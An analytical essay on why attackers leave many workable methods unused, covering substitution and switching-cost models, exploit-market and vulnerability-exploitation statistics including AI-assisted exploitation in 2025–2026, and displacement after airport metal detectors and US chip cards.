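# Why dangerous capabilities often go unused, and what that means for threat models

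## How attackers choose between old and new methods

Criminals and terrorists leave many workable attacks unused. Researchers demonstrate a new way to break into a device or deceive a computer system, officials warn the public about it, and years later there is still no known victim. Criminologists, economists and computer security researchers have tried to explain why. The question matters to governments and companies because they have to decide which dangers to prepare for, and AI systems keep adding to what attackers could do.

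A capability is something an attacker could do with existing tools, whether or not anyone does it. A threat model describes who might attack, why, how, and how likely and harmful the attack would be. Including a capability in a threat model requires some reason to think somebody would choose to use it.

A small example is "juice jacking", which means tampering with a public USB charging point to infect a phone or copy its data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, traces the term to a 2011 article about a demonstration at a hacker conference. In 2013 researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology built a charger that infected an up-to-date Apple device within a minute, and in March 2025 the US Transportation Security Administration was telling travellers not to plug their phones into airport USB ports. Yet Tom Kirkham, the founder of a security services company,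 says in Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking* that there are no confirmed cases outside studies and demonstrations. Ashley Allen, a security engineer quoted in the same article, says this is because "there are much easier ways of getting the required access."

Research on attacks against machine learning showed the same pattern on a larger scale. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared the many published algorithms for fooling machine learning systems with evidence from industry. Actual attackers used simple tactics, so companies had given the elaborate attacks low priority. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that academics are better placed to show that a system is vulnerable than to build and maintain a production-quality defence, so papers on attacks pile up. This partly explains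 the gap between published and actual attacks, and it means that the number of demonstrations reflects what academics can publish much more than what criminals want.

Some of the gap may also reflect unrecorded attacks. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn that the most expensive software attacks often hit targets that never appear in ordinary breach statistics. A lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against mass use but weaker evidence against rare, targeted use.

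### The decision rule

An attacker considering a new method already has a next-best option, which is what they would do if that method were unavailable. This may be no attack at all. According to *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, a POP Center guide for police, bank robbers don't need a fixed sum from crime, so if robbery became harder, they would rob less and live on less.

Substitution means replacing one method with another that achieves the same aim at lower cost or risk. Pesoli and colleagues make it central to their account of computer crime. They argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to their objective, which is one reason many software flaws go unexploited. A complement is something else a method needs before it is worth using, such as a way to collect the money. The switching cost is the one-time expense and effort of changing methods, which includes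 learning the new method, getting new tools and finding new partners.

With these terms the decision rule is short. An attacker changes method when the expected gain over the next-best option, for as long as the attacker expects to operate, exceeds the switching cost. In symbols, the attacker switches if

(N − B) × T > S

where N is what the new method nets per week, B is what the next-best option nets per week, T is the number of weeks the attacker expects to stay in business, and S is the switching cost. Dividing S by (N − B) gives the payback time.

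N has to be an average over all attempts, including the failures, so an attack that looks easy against one chosen victim can lose money when used against many people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

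Suppose an attacker's old method nets 80 a week, in arbitrary units of money. A new method costs 200 to set up, then brings in 130 a week and costs 30 a week to run, so it nets 100. The extra 20 a week would repay the set-up cost in 10 weeks. An attacker who expects to be out of business in 8 weeks would gain only 160 from that 200, and so stays with the old method. If the running cost fell to 20 a week, the new method would net 30 a week more than the old one and repay its set-up cost in just under 7 weeks. Over 8 weeks the attacker would gain 240, more than the set-up cost, and so would switch.

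The result is the same if the old method gets worse and the new one stays the same. If a bank's new controls cut the old method's takings from 80 to 70, the weekly gain from switching is again 30.

Doubt about whether a method will work matters as much as its price. Suppose the attacker is unsure whether the cheaper version of the new method will work, and would return to the old one at once if it failed. The attacker spends the 200 either way but gets the 240 only if the method works, so switching makes sense only when the chance of success is better than five in six. Watching somebody else succeed can raise an attacker's estimate above that threshold even if the cost stays the same.

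How suddenly attackers adopt a new method depends on how similar they are. At a running cost of 30, only attackers who expect to last more than 10 weeks switch; at 20, everyone who expects to last at least 7 weeks does. If most attackers expect to last about 8 weeks, this modest fall in cost leads nearly all of them to switch together, but if their expectations range from a week to several years, only a few switch. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts sudden adoption of AI agents, arguing that falling costs make limited uptake "an unstable equilibrium". That is plausible if many attackers are close to the point of switching, but the paper bases its prediction on past cases of automation and doesn't measure how close attackers are now.

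The rule also affects how to read tests of AI systems. Uplift is how much an AI system improves what a person can do, compared with a stated baseline, which is the tools and help the tester assumes the person has without that system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) looks for uplift in the likelihood that an attack succeeds, the volume of attacks and the ability to take on better-defended targets, each compared with having no access to AI. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. If, to invent figures again, 40 people in 100 finish a task with an AI system, 30 with a search engine and 5 with neither, the uplift is 10 percentage points over the search engine and 35 over having neither.

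Uplift to a new method doesn't always change what attackers do. If an AI tool cuts the new method's running cost in the example from 30 to 26, payback still takes more than 8 weeks, so the attacker keeps using the old method. If the cost falls further to 24, the attacker switches. Threat modellers can learn little from the size of an uplift unless they also estimate how close attackers already were to switching.

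### Five explanations of non-use

The first possible explanation is that the unused method may work perfectly well, but attackers have a substitute that also works and takes fewer resources. This is the reason Allen gives for attackers not using juice jacking.

A method can go unused even when attackers have no cheaper alternative, because they lack something else they need to benefit from it. *Security* (2018) finds that mass attacks on computers generally depend on how easy the attack is and whether attackers can consistently make money from it. An easy attack stays rare if they can't. Targeted attacks are different because one success against a valuable victim may repay the whole effort.

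Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett (2018) review the research on deterrence in *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology* and report that the certainty of apprehension appears to deter far more than the severity of the sentence. Allen told Communications of the ACM that a newer charger attack would have a good chance of being discovered quickly if criminals deployed it widely. Discovery raises the risk of arrest and also leaves attackers less time to recover the set-up cost.

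Some methods do not give attackers what they want. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, use car theft to show that people who commit the same legal offence can have different aims. A joyrider wants acceleration, a thief who strips cars for parts may prefer an older model, and someone who just wants to get home takes whichever car is easiest to steal. Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, found that terrorist groups differed markedly in their choice of technology, and that different weapons suited different kinds of operation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning into categories, including one for attacks that would not satisfy a real attacker's goals even if they worked.

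The remaining explanations are ignorance and habit, since attackers may not have heard of a method or may never have reconsidered the one they use. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites evidence that attackers reuse the same software exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. Habit would explain this, but the decision rule would explain it equally well if the old exploits still made money and new ones were costly to prepare.

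As that case shows, a record of non-use seldom identifies its own cause. Changes in circumstances are more informative.

| Explanation | What should bring the method into use | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper substitute | The old method becomes dearer or stops working, while the new one stays the same | Attackers who know of the new method and can say what they prefer to it |
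| Missing complement | The missing piece arrives, while the method itself stays the same | Early attempts that work technically and earn nothing |
| Fear of capture | Enforcement weakens, or attackers find a safer place to work from | Use by attackers beyond the reach of the police, and avoidance by the rest |
| Poor fit with the aim | Attackers with a different aim appear | Continued non-use even when the method is cheap and safe |
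| Ignorance or habit | Publicity or one visible success, with costs unchanged | Newcomers taking up the method before established attackers do |

The best time to learn why attackers aren't using a new method is when the old one stops working. If they then adopt the new method, they had probably avoided it because the old one was easier or cheaper. If they switch to a third method or give up, something else was keeping them from the new one. Several obstacles can operate at once, and removing one will then appear to have no effect.

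### Rational choice and its limits

The decision rule comes from an eighteenth-century idea about crime. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham treated offenders as people who weigh pleasure against pain. For most of the twentieth century, criminologists instead looked for differences in offenders' biology, psychology or upbringing. The economist Gary Becker revived the older view in a 1968 essay. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield in other activities. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, but not necessarily in their basic motives.

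Pogarsky and colleagues write a simple version of the model as a formula. A person should offend if

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y) > U(status quo)

where p is the probability of detection and punishment, Y the benefit of the crime, f the punishment, and U the value the person puts on each outcome. Becker's question was whether to offend at all. Putting the next-best option in place of the status quo, and adding a switching cost, turns it into a question about which method to use.

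Criminologists who adopted the approach loosened its assumptions. Felson and Clarke describe offenders who think before they act, "even if only for a moment", but consider only a few immediate benefits and drawbacks and rarely have all the facts. Even this may overstate how well offenders judge their options. *Uncertainty and heuristics in offender decision-making* (2022) reports interviews with 200 adults who had three or more convictions for theft, burglary or robbery. Many, especially those who abused drugs or alcohol, had distorted ideas of the effort, risk and reward involved, and some relied on intuition to the point of superstition. People with that many convictions may judge risk worse than offenders who escape conviction, so the finding does not apply directly to a well-run fraud business. It does mean that the rule has to use the attacker's own estimates, which can be badly wrong.

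Some errors in weighing risks are systematic. People tend to avoid gambles when they stand to gain and accept them when they face a loss, as Pogarsky and colleagues explain in their account of prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk. This implies that an attacker with a steady income would turn down an uncertain new method even at good odds, but would try it at poor odds once that income had collapsed.

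A deeper objection concerns motive. Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, accepts that rational choice explains much property crime but argues that it fails for "expressive" crimes such as drunken assault or hoax emergency calls, where emotion and excitement matter more than gain. Farrell (2010), in *Situational crime prevention and its discontents*, replies that such crimes fit the framework readily. Farrell is right that status or excitement can be counted as a benefit, but this makes the rule hard to refute, because nobody can measure the thrill separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The rule is therefore most reliable when attackers want money, and applying it to other attackers requires independent evidence of their aims.

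Terrorist groups are the obvious case of attackers who want something else, and they rely heavily on imitation. Small Wars Journal summarises an article in which Rueben Dass argues that terrorist groups rarely invent and mostly innovate by adapting and copying existing tools. Goals, leadership and ideology all shape the decision to innovate. In the article itself, which GNET published, Dass notes that groups debated at length whether weapons of mass destruction were religiously justified but hardly discussed whether drones were. Dass also finds that groups often adapt their doctrine to fit a strategic goal once a technology has proven effective. A group may therefore drop its stated objection to a method after another group succeeds with it.

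## Software flaws that nobody attacks

Companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and attackers use very few of them. Public catalogues list the flaws and security companies record many of the attacks, so non-use is easier to measure for software flaws than for almost any other dangerous capability. Most of the attackers want money, and most have an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that still works on many computers.

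### Why most careless users escape harm

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a paper by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, collects evidence that most internet users don't regularly lose their accounts, even though many have poor password habits. In one survey it cites, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 14% had never changed their banking password. Yet estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year were below 5%. Security engineers have traditionally assumed that people are only as safe as their weakest point, because an attacker will find it and use it. If that were true of everyone, the share of users losing accounts would be much higher.

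The weakest-point assumption pictures one attacker studying one victim. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that even two million attackers would be outnumbered 1,000 to one by the internet's two billion users. Most attackers therefore try the same thing on a great many people, without knowing who will fall for it. An attack on N people makes money only if

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) > C

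where p is each person's chance of falling for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that person, s is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud anyway, and C is the cost of attacking all N people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $1,000 to attack 100,000 people, that one in 1,000 falls for it, and that each victim is worth $40 to the attacker. The 100 victims are worth $4,000. If banks stop 80% of the thefts, the attacker collects $800 and loses $200 overall. Reaching each person costs only $0.01, so attacking just the victims would be very profitable, but the attacker can't identify them in advance. If banks stopped only 70% of the thefts, the attacker would collect $1,200 and make a profit of $200.

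Careful people protect careless ones because their precautions lower an attack's average return, and if the attack becomes unprofitable, nobody suffers it. Florêncio and Herley conclude that everyone can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. Competition among attackers lowers the return further, because several of them may break into the same poorly protected account and have to share what is in it.

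Attackers could avoid this problem by choosing victims better, but that is hard when profitable victims are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates that the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among others. For comparison, by the article's figures, a positive mammogram is about 14 times more common among women with cancer than among those without it.

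Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who want revenge, fame or a particular victim's secrets. Someone determined to break into a specific company will look for its weakest point.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that attackers on the web were using about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. Their explanation is that a reliable exploit takes a lot of expert time to build but very little effort to maintain. An attacker who already has a working exploit therefore has little reason to get another.

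In their model, the attacker pays to build a first exploit and then earns money from the computers it works on. Their number shrinks as owners install fixes, and the attacker's income shrinks with it. At any point the attacker can pay again for a new exploit, which may work on computers that the old one couldn't reach. The payback rule in the previous section says whether to switch, and this model adds when. The best time to introduce the new exploit is

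T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

where C is the cost of building it, r is the income from each infected computer, M is the number of extra computers it would reach, λ is the rate at which owners install fixes, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive, and less long if each computer earns more or the exploit reaches more new ones.

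The wait depends on the logarithm of the cost, so a moderate fall in cost has a limited effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new exploit reaches no extra computers, that 1/δ is 100 days and that C/r is 50. The attacker waits about 391 days. Halving the cost cuts the wait to 322 days, and each further halving takes off another 69. The wait disappears only when the cost falls to a fiftieth of its original level. Many security standards assume an attacker who will use any available flaw, which in this model is the special case where exploits cost nothing to build.

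The model predicts that large-scale attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would mostly reach computers they can already infect. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, and that they will be slow to adopt new exploits, typically taking more than 100 days.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They compared pairs of successive attacks on similar computers to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first, because they couldn't see when attackers built their exploits. This gave them about 2.3 million observations.

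For every kind of software, the most common pairs of attacks used the same flaw twice. The second attack became as likely to use a new flaw as the old one only after about 800 days, and even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. The results for ease of exploitation were also in the predicted direction, although the full statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked.

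The results for server software were inconclusive. Those for Internet Explorer contradicted the first prediction, because attackers had used two flaws in the same version. This exception came from a single pair of flaws that could be exploited with almost the same code, so the second exploit took very little extra work. That fits the model, and it is also the best clue in the data to what attackers do when a new exploit requires no up-front work.

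The slow turnover is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few people may have the skill to write exploits, or that attackers may struggle to find suppliers, and either could produce the same delays. The records also include only attacks that Symantec's products recognised, and they stop in 2013.

### Prices in a Russian exploit market

Most attackers don't build their own exploits. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes a Russian market where attackers buy or rent them. Allodi first got access in 2011. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the market expelled all inactive members, and Allodi spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums before getting back in.

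The cheapest products were exploit kits, which bundle several exploits into a service that customers rent. Renting one for three weeks cost about $700 on average, while exploits sold separately averaged nearly $3,000 and went up to $8,000. Kits also contained older exploits. Half of them reached the market more than nine months after the flaw became public, compared with about two and a half months for those sold separately. Sellers typically took six months to release another exploit for the same company's software, and sometimes about two years.

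Renting out attack tools spreads the fixed cost of developing them over many customers, so each pays little. It also means the customers all attack the same few flaws, which may be why attacks are so concentrated.

Allodi then compared the market with Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. Each doubling of an exploit's price was associated with half the odds of finding it in use at scale, and each doubling of the number of replies to the seller's advertisement with twice the odds. These are correlations from one market with 38 packages on sale, and prices fall as exploits age, so price may not be what drives adoption. Still, few studies come closer to observing attackers respond to relative cost.

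### Flaws and attacks in 2025 and 2026

The existence of an exploit doesn't mean that anyone will use it. VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of attacks on software, counted more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 and found exploit code for 10,480 of them, although some of that code was AI-generated and didn't work (VulnCheck, 2026). Attackers used about 420 of the 48,000 flaws, just under 1%, before the year ended.

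VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 45% more software flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Evidence of attack appeared for the first time for 495 flaws, an increase of only 10%. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio is only a rough guide to the share of flaws that attackers use, because many of the 495 were published in earlier years and attackers may still exploit some of the new ones.

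Attacks are also starting sooner. The median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's counts show where the change came from:

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
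| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The share of flaws first attacked before or at publication fell. The largest proportional increase was in flaws first attacked between a day and a month after publication, which numbered 80 in all of 2025 and 75 in only six months of 2026. This group matters most for judging whether exploits are becoming easier to develop, because these attackers could have worked from the published information.

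Other counts differ, some sharply. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, but a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. Microsoft's September 2026 release covered 975 flaws, of which attackers had used three. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that confirmed attacks on new high-severity flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

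According to Rapid7, 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median of 80 days unless the two companies count different sets of flaws. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication, which lengthens its median. Exploitation may also have sped up over the summer, which would explain some of the gap.

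### Does AI remove the fixed cost?

AI can make it easier to find flaws and to build exploits, and the work-averse model is about the effort of building exploits. Attackers were already ignoring nearly all of the flaws they could read about, so finding more shouldn't change their behaviour much.

By the middle of 2026, VulnCheck had identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for flaws in general. Project Glasswing, run by the AI company Anthropic, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Of these, 126 had become published flaws, and attackers had used one of those. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that VulnCheck's researcher had concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

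The low rate of attacks is probably not because the flaws are minor. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws discovered by AI would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer. The rate could still rise, since many of these flaws are new and attackers often take months or years to use one.

Newer evidence on building exploits is more worrying. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about, before a fix was public. Google had already reported an AI-built exploit in May 2026. At the end of August, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them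 schools, in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang (2026) report in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that the agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

That operator had almost no fixed cost left. If the same became true for many attackers, the model implies that they would stop waiting for old exploits to lose their effectiveness. The overall figures suggest that this has begun but not gone far. Attacks start sooner, but the number of flaws under attack has grown slowly by VulnCheck's count. Attackers may need more time to adopt the new tools. Or exploits may never have been the main constraint, since some researchers argue that criminals already have access to more victims than they can make money from.

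The prediction of slow adoption therefore looks the most likely to fail. The prediction that attackers will use only one exploit per version may hold longer, because a second exploit for the same computers earns little extra even if it is free. The Internet Explorer case shows that attackers will sometimes use a second one anyway.

### Few flaws can still do great harm

None of these rates measure harm, and a single flaw can do enormous damage. The August campaign needed only two flaws. Allodi cites a study of about 20 flaws that attackers had used before anyone else knew of them. Two accounted for millions of attacks, and most of the others for a few dozen each. The rate can also fall without anyone being safer. For example, if attackers used 10 out of 1,000 flaws one year and 10 equally harmful ones out of 2,000 the next, the rate would halve but the harm would stay the same.

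Defenders benefit when attacks concentrate on a few flaws. In another study that Allodi cites, the top 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks on most types of software, so fixing those first would prevent most of the attacks. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking attacks on the one flaw that attackers use may sometimes be better than updating the whole program, since updates can disrupt other things.

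This is good evidence against the claim that every serious flaw is equally urgent. It is less reassuring about total harm, because defenders have to identify the dangerous flaws in time. Of the flaws newly found under attack in the first half of 2026, 23% had evidence of attack on or before the day they were published. US government guidance now recommends fixing the riskiest flaws in as little as three days, but the August operator, starting from scratch, reached a first victim in only four hours.

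## Airport screening and chip cards: what attackers did when one method became harder

The decision rule predicts that attackers will change method if the old one becomes hard or dangerous enough, even if the alternatives have not improved. Airport metal detectors and chip payment cards are a good test of this prediction because each made a common crime much harder without changing what the criminals wanted. They also show how difficult it is to measure displacement, which means attackers switching to another method, target or place after one becomes harder.

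### Metal detectors in airports

In the late 1960s, hijacking an aircraft was a fairly reliable way to reach Cuba, extort money or publicise a cause. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) found that from 1961 to 1965 the authorities caught 80% of US hijackers within a year, but in 1968 they caught only 15%. Attempts rose sharply, and *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) counted 39 on flights from US airports in 1969 and 64 on flights from other countries in 1970.

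US airports introduced metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere followed. Hijackers made only two attempts on flights from the United States that year. Landes estimated that without screening, and with the risk of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the 11 that occurred.

These figures don't reveal whether would-be hijackers did something else instead. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for an answer in quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their method predicts each kind of attack from the recent history of all of them, then tests whether the level shifted when a new policy began. A simplified version with two kinds of attack would be

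Hₜ = a + bHₜ₋₁ + cKₜ₋₁ + dDₜ + eₜ

where H is the number of hijackings in a quarter, K is the number of other hostage-takings, D is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards, and e is whatever the equation fails to predict. A matching equation predicts K. The term d is the shift that came with the detectors, after allowing for recent levels of both kinds of attack. If d is negative for hijackings and positive for other hostage-takings, terrorists may have substituted one for the other.

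Enders and Sandler found that attackers switched methods after airport screening began in 1973. Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that hijackings fell by 14 a quarter, from just over 16 worldwide before 1973, while hostage incidents that didn't involve aircraft rose by almost 12 a quarter and assassinations by 7. Threats and attacks on diplomatic targets also became less common, so these three figures don't add up to the change in all terrorism.

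Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so they turn to similar attacks when one kind requires more resources. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that kidnapping was a close substitute for hijacking because both could bring ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy media coverage.

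Other studies found changes in broadly the same directions. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no statistically significant change in the total. This is consistent with complete displacement but doesn't prove it, because the data vary so much that a moderate change in the total could easily go undetected.

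### Who stopped hijacking?

A shift in 1973 could have had several causes. Dugan and colleagues list six major measures against hijacking in two and a half years. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and the US aviation authority tightened its screening rules twice in 1972. Within a month of the first metal detectors, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and police officers began to guard passenger checkpoints. These last three measures came so close together that Dugan and colleagues had to treat them as one.

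They then measured the time from each of 826 hijacking attempts up to 1985 to the next attempt. After the measures of early 1973, attempts without a terrorist motive became significantly less frequent, but terrorist attempts did not. One reason may be that there were too few terrorist cases to detect an effect, since only five started in the United States.

Some of the extra kidnappings after airport screening began may have come from groups that would have carried them out anyway, rather than from terrorists switching from hijacking. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count the diversion of a US domestic flight to Cuba as international terrorism if the hijacker had a political purpose, which includes seeking asylum. If the 1993 study counted cases the same way, many of the hijackings that stopped were by people who only wanted to get to Cuba and had no use for a kidnapping or an assassination.

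Imitation could also explain part of the fall. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier study of US hijackings between 1968 and 1972, in which each successful hijacking by someone seeking transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful one for extortion led to two. Screening that stopped one hijacker would then also have prevented some copycat attempts, and the would-be imitators may not have had any other crime in mind.

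The fortification of US embassies in October 1976 is somewhat better evidence of displacement, because the attackers' choice of victims makes their aims clearer. Sandler reports that attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected compounds increased.

### Chip cards in the United States

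Card criminals want money or goods they can sell, and for years one of the easiest ways to get them was to copy a card's magnetic stripe data onto a counterfeit and use it in a shop. A chip is much harder to copy. Britain began moving to chip cards around 2004, but American shops had little reason to accept them until October 2015, when the card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for more of the losses from counterfeits.

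The Federal Reserve, quoted in PYMNTS's *Credit And Debit Cards Account For More Than Two-Thirds Of US Payments*, found that counterfeiting made up a much larger share of card fraud in the United States in 2015 than in countries further along in adopting chip cards. That suggests chips reduce counterfeiting, but its smaller share in those countries could instead reflect more fraud of other kinds.

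The Federal Reserve's figures for the next year are more informative. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report that chip payments grew from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016. Fraud changed as follows:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.05bn | $2.62bn |
| Use of a stolen card number, usually remotely | $2.88bn | $3.46bn |
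| Lost or stolen cards | $0.73bn | $0.81bn |
| Cards obtained with a false application | $0.21bn | $0.36bn |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| All remote fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| Total | $7.07bn | $7.48bn |

The last three rows group the same fraud by where it happened, so they overlap with the first four. In-person fraud fell by $0.77bn and remote fraud rose by $1.17bn, but counterfeiters switching methods can't account for all of that rise. People were also buying more online, so remote fraud would have increased even if no counterfeiter had changed method.

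Gerdes and colleagues also give fraud as a share of spending, which helps account for growth in spending. Remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents per $100 spent, and in-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents. Their figures imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. At the 2015 rate of fraud, this growth alone would have added $0.37bn to remote fraud, about a third of the increase.

Fraud rates were already rising before 2015. Two earlier Federal Reserve surveys show that in-person and remote card fraud each grew by about 65% between 2012 and 2015, or 18% a year. If both would have kept growing at that pace without chips, then chips prevented much more in-person fraud than the simple comparison suggests, and much less of the rise in remote fraud can be attributed to them.

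The table below shows how much fraud was displaced under each assumption about what would have happened without chips. It counts all remote fraud above the expected level as displaced.

| Assumption about fraud without chips | In-person fraud prevented | Extra remote fraud | Share displaced | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dollar value as in 2015 | $0.77bn | $1.17bn | 152% | −$0.4bn |
| Same share of spending as in 2015 | $0.88bn | $0.80bn | 90% | $0.1bn |
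| Continued growth of 18% a year | $1.43bn | $0.56bn | 39% | $0.9bn |

The top row is the least believable, because spending was clearly growing. Choosing between the other two is harder, because steady growth of 18% is a strong assumption and the 2012 figures are rough. The Federal Reserve produced them by multiplying a single month's fraud by 12. Criminals may also have been getting better at online fraud for reasons unrelated to chips, in which case even 39% could be too high. Some displacement is likely, since the share of fraud committed remotely barely changed between 2012 and 2015 and then rose from 48% to 61% in a year. How much is very uncertain, and Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years of data.

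Most in-person spending in 2016 also didn't use chips yet, and many cards and terminals still supported the magnetic stripe as a backup. Counterfeiters could therefore use their old method in plenty of places, which may be why counterfeit fraud fell by only 14%.

### Comparing places

Evaluators of local crime prevention have a better way to separate displacement from a general trend. They count crimes in the area with the new measure, in a surrounding zone where displaced offenders would probably go, and in a similar area far enough away to serve as a control.

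Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town fits better locks in one neighbourhood. Burglaries there fall from 200 to 120 a year, while those in the surrounding streets rise from 100 to 110. In the control area they fall from 1,000 to 900. Without the locks, we would expect the same 10% drop elsewhere, to 180 in the neighbourhood and 90 in the surrounding streets. The locks therefore cut burglaries in the neighbourhood by 60, but a third of those (20) moved to the surrounding streets, leaving a net reduction of 40. An evaluator who ignored the control area would see 80 fewer burglaries in the neighbourhood and 10 more in the surrounding streets, and would conclude that only an eighth had moved.

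If burglary had been rising everywhere, the same mistake would have made displacement look larger than it was. The card figures have this problem because chips spread across the whole country, leaving no comparable group of American shoppers and criminals to serve as a control.

Even a careful comparison of places can miss displacement if offenders travel beyond the surrounding zone, wait for another time of day or switch to a different crime. Evaluators have to decide in advance where to look, and the more places and crimes they include, the harder it is to tell a small increase from ordinary variation.

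### How often crime moves

The criminologists Guerette and Bowers (2009) carried out one of the most comprehensive reviews of displacement, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises in a guide for police. They examined 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations, and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27%.

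Criminologists call the second effect a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know exactly where a new measure applies, and so avoid a wider area than they need to. Others may decide that finding a new target is too much trouble.

When evaluators checked for each type of displacement, they found offenders moving to another time in 36% of checks, moving to another target in 33%, and changing tactics in 22%. Changing tactics is the closest equivalent to the switches in this section, and its lower figure fits the idea that learning a new method takes more effort than waiting a few hours. The figure may also be low because evaluators have trouble spotting a change of tactics, since police records often contain little about how an offender committed a crime.

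These percentages are shares of the checks, not of the crime that moved. A check counts as displacement whether 1% or 90% of the prevented crimes reappeared elsewhere. As the guide's *Appendix A* explains, many of the studies had weak designs, and most didn't allow a comparison between displacement and the crime prevented. Only 13 had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to attempt one. In those, displacement was on average smaller than the amount of crime prevented.

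*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies in medium-sized and large areas, found that displacement was uncommon, although measures that cover larger areas might be expected to show more of it, or at least to catch offenders who move further.

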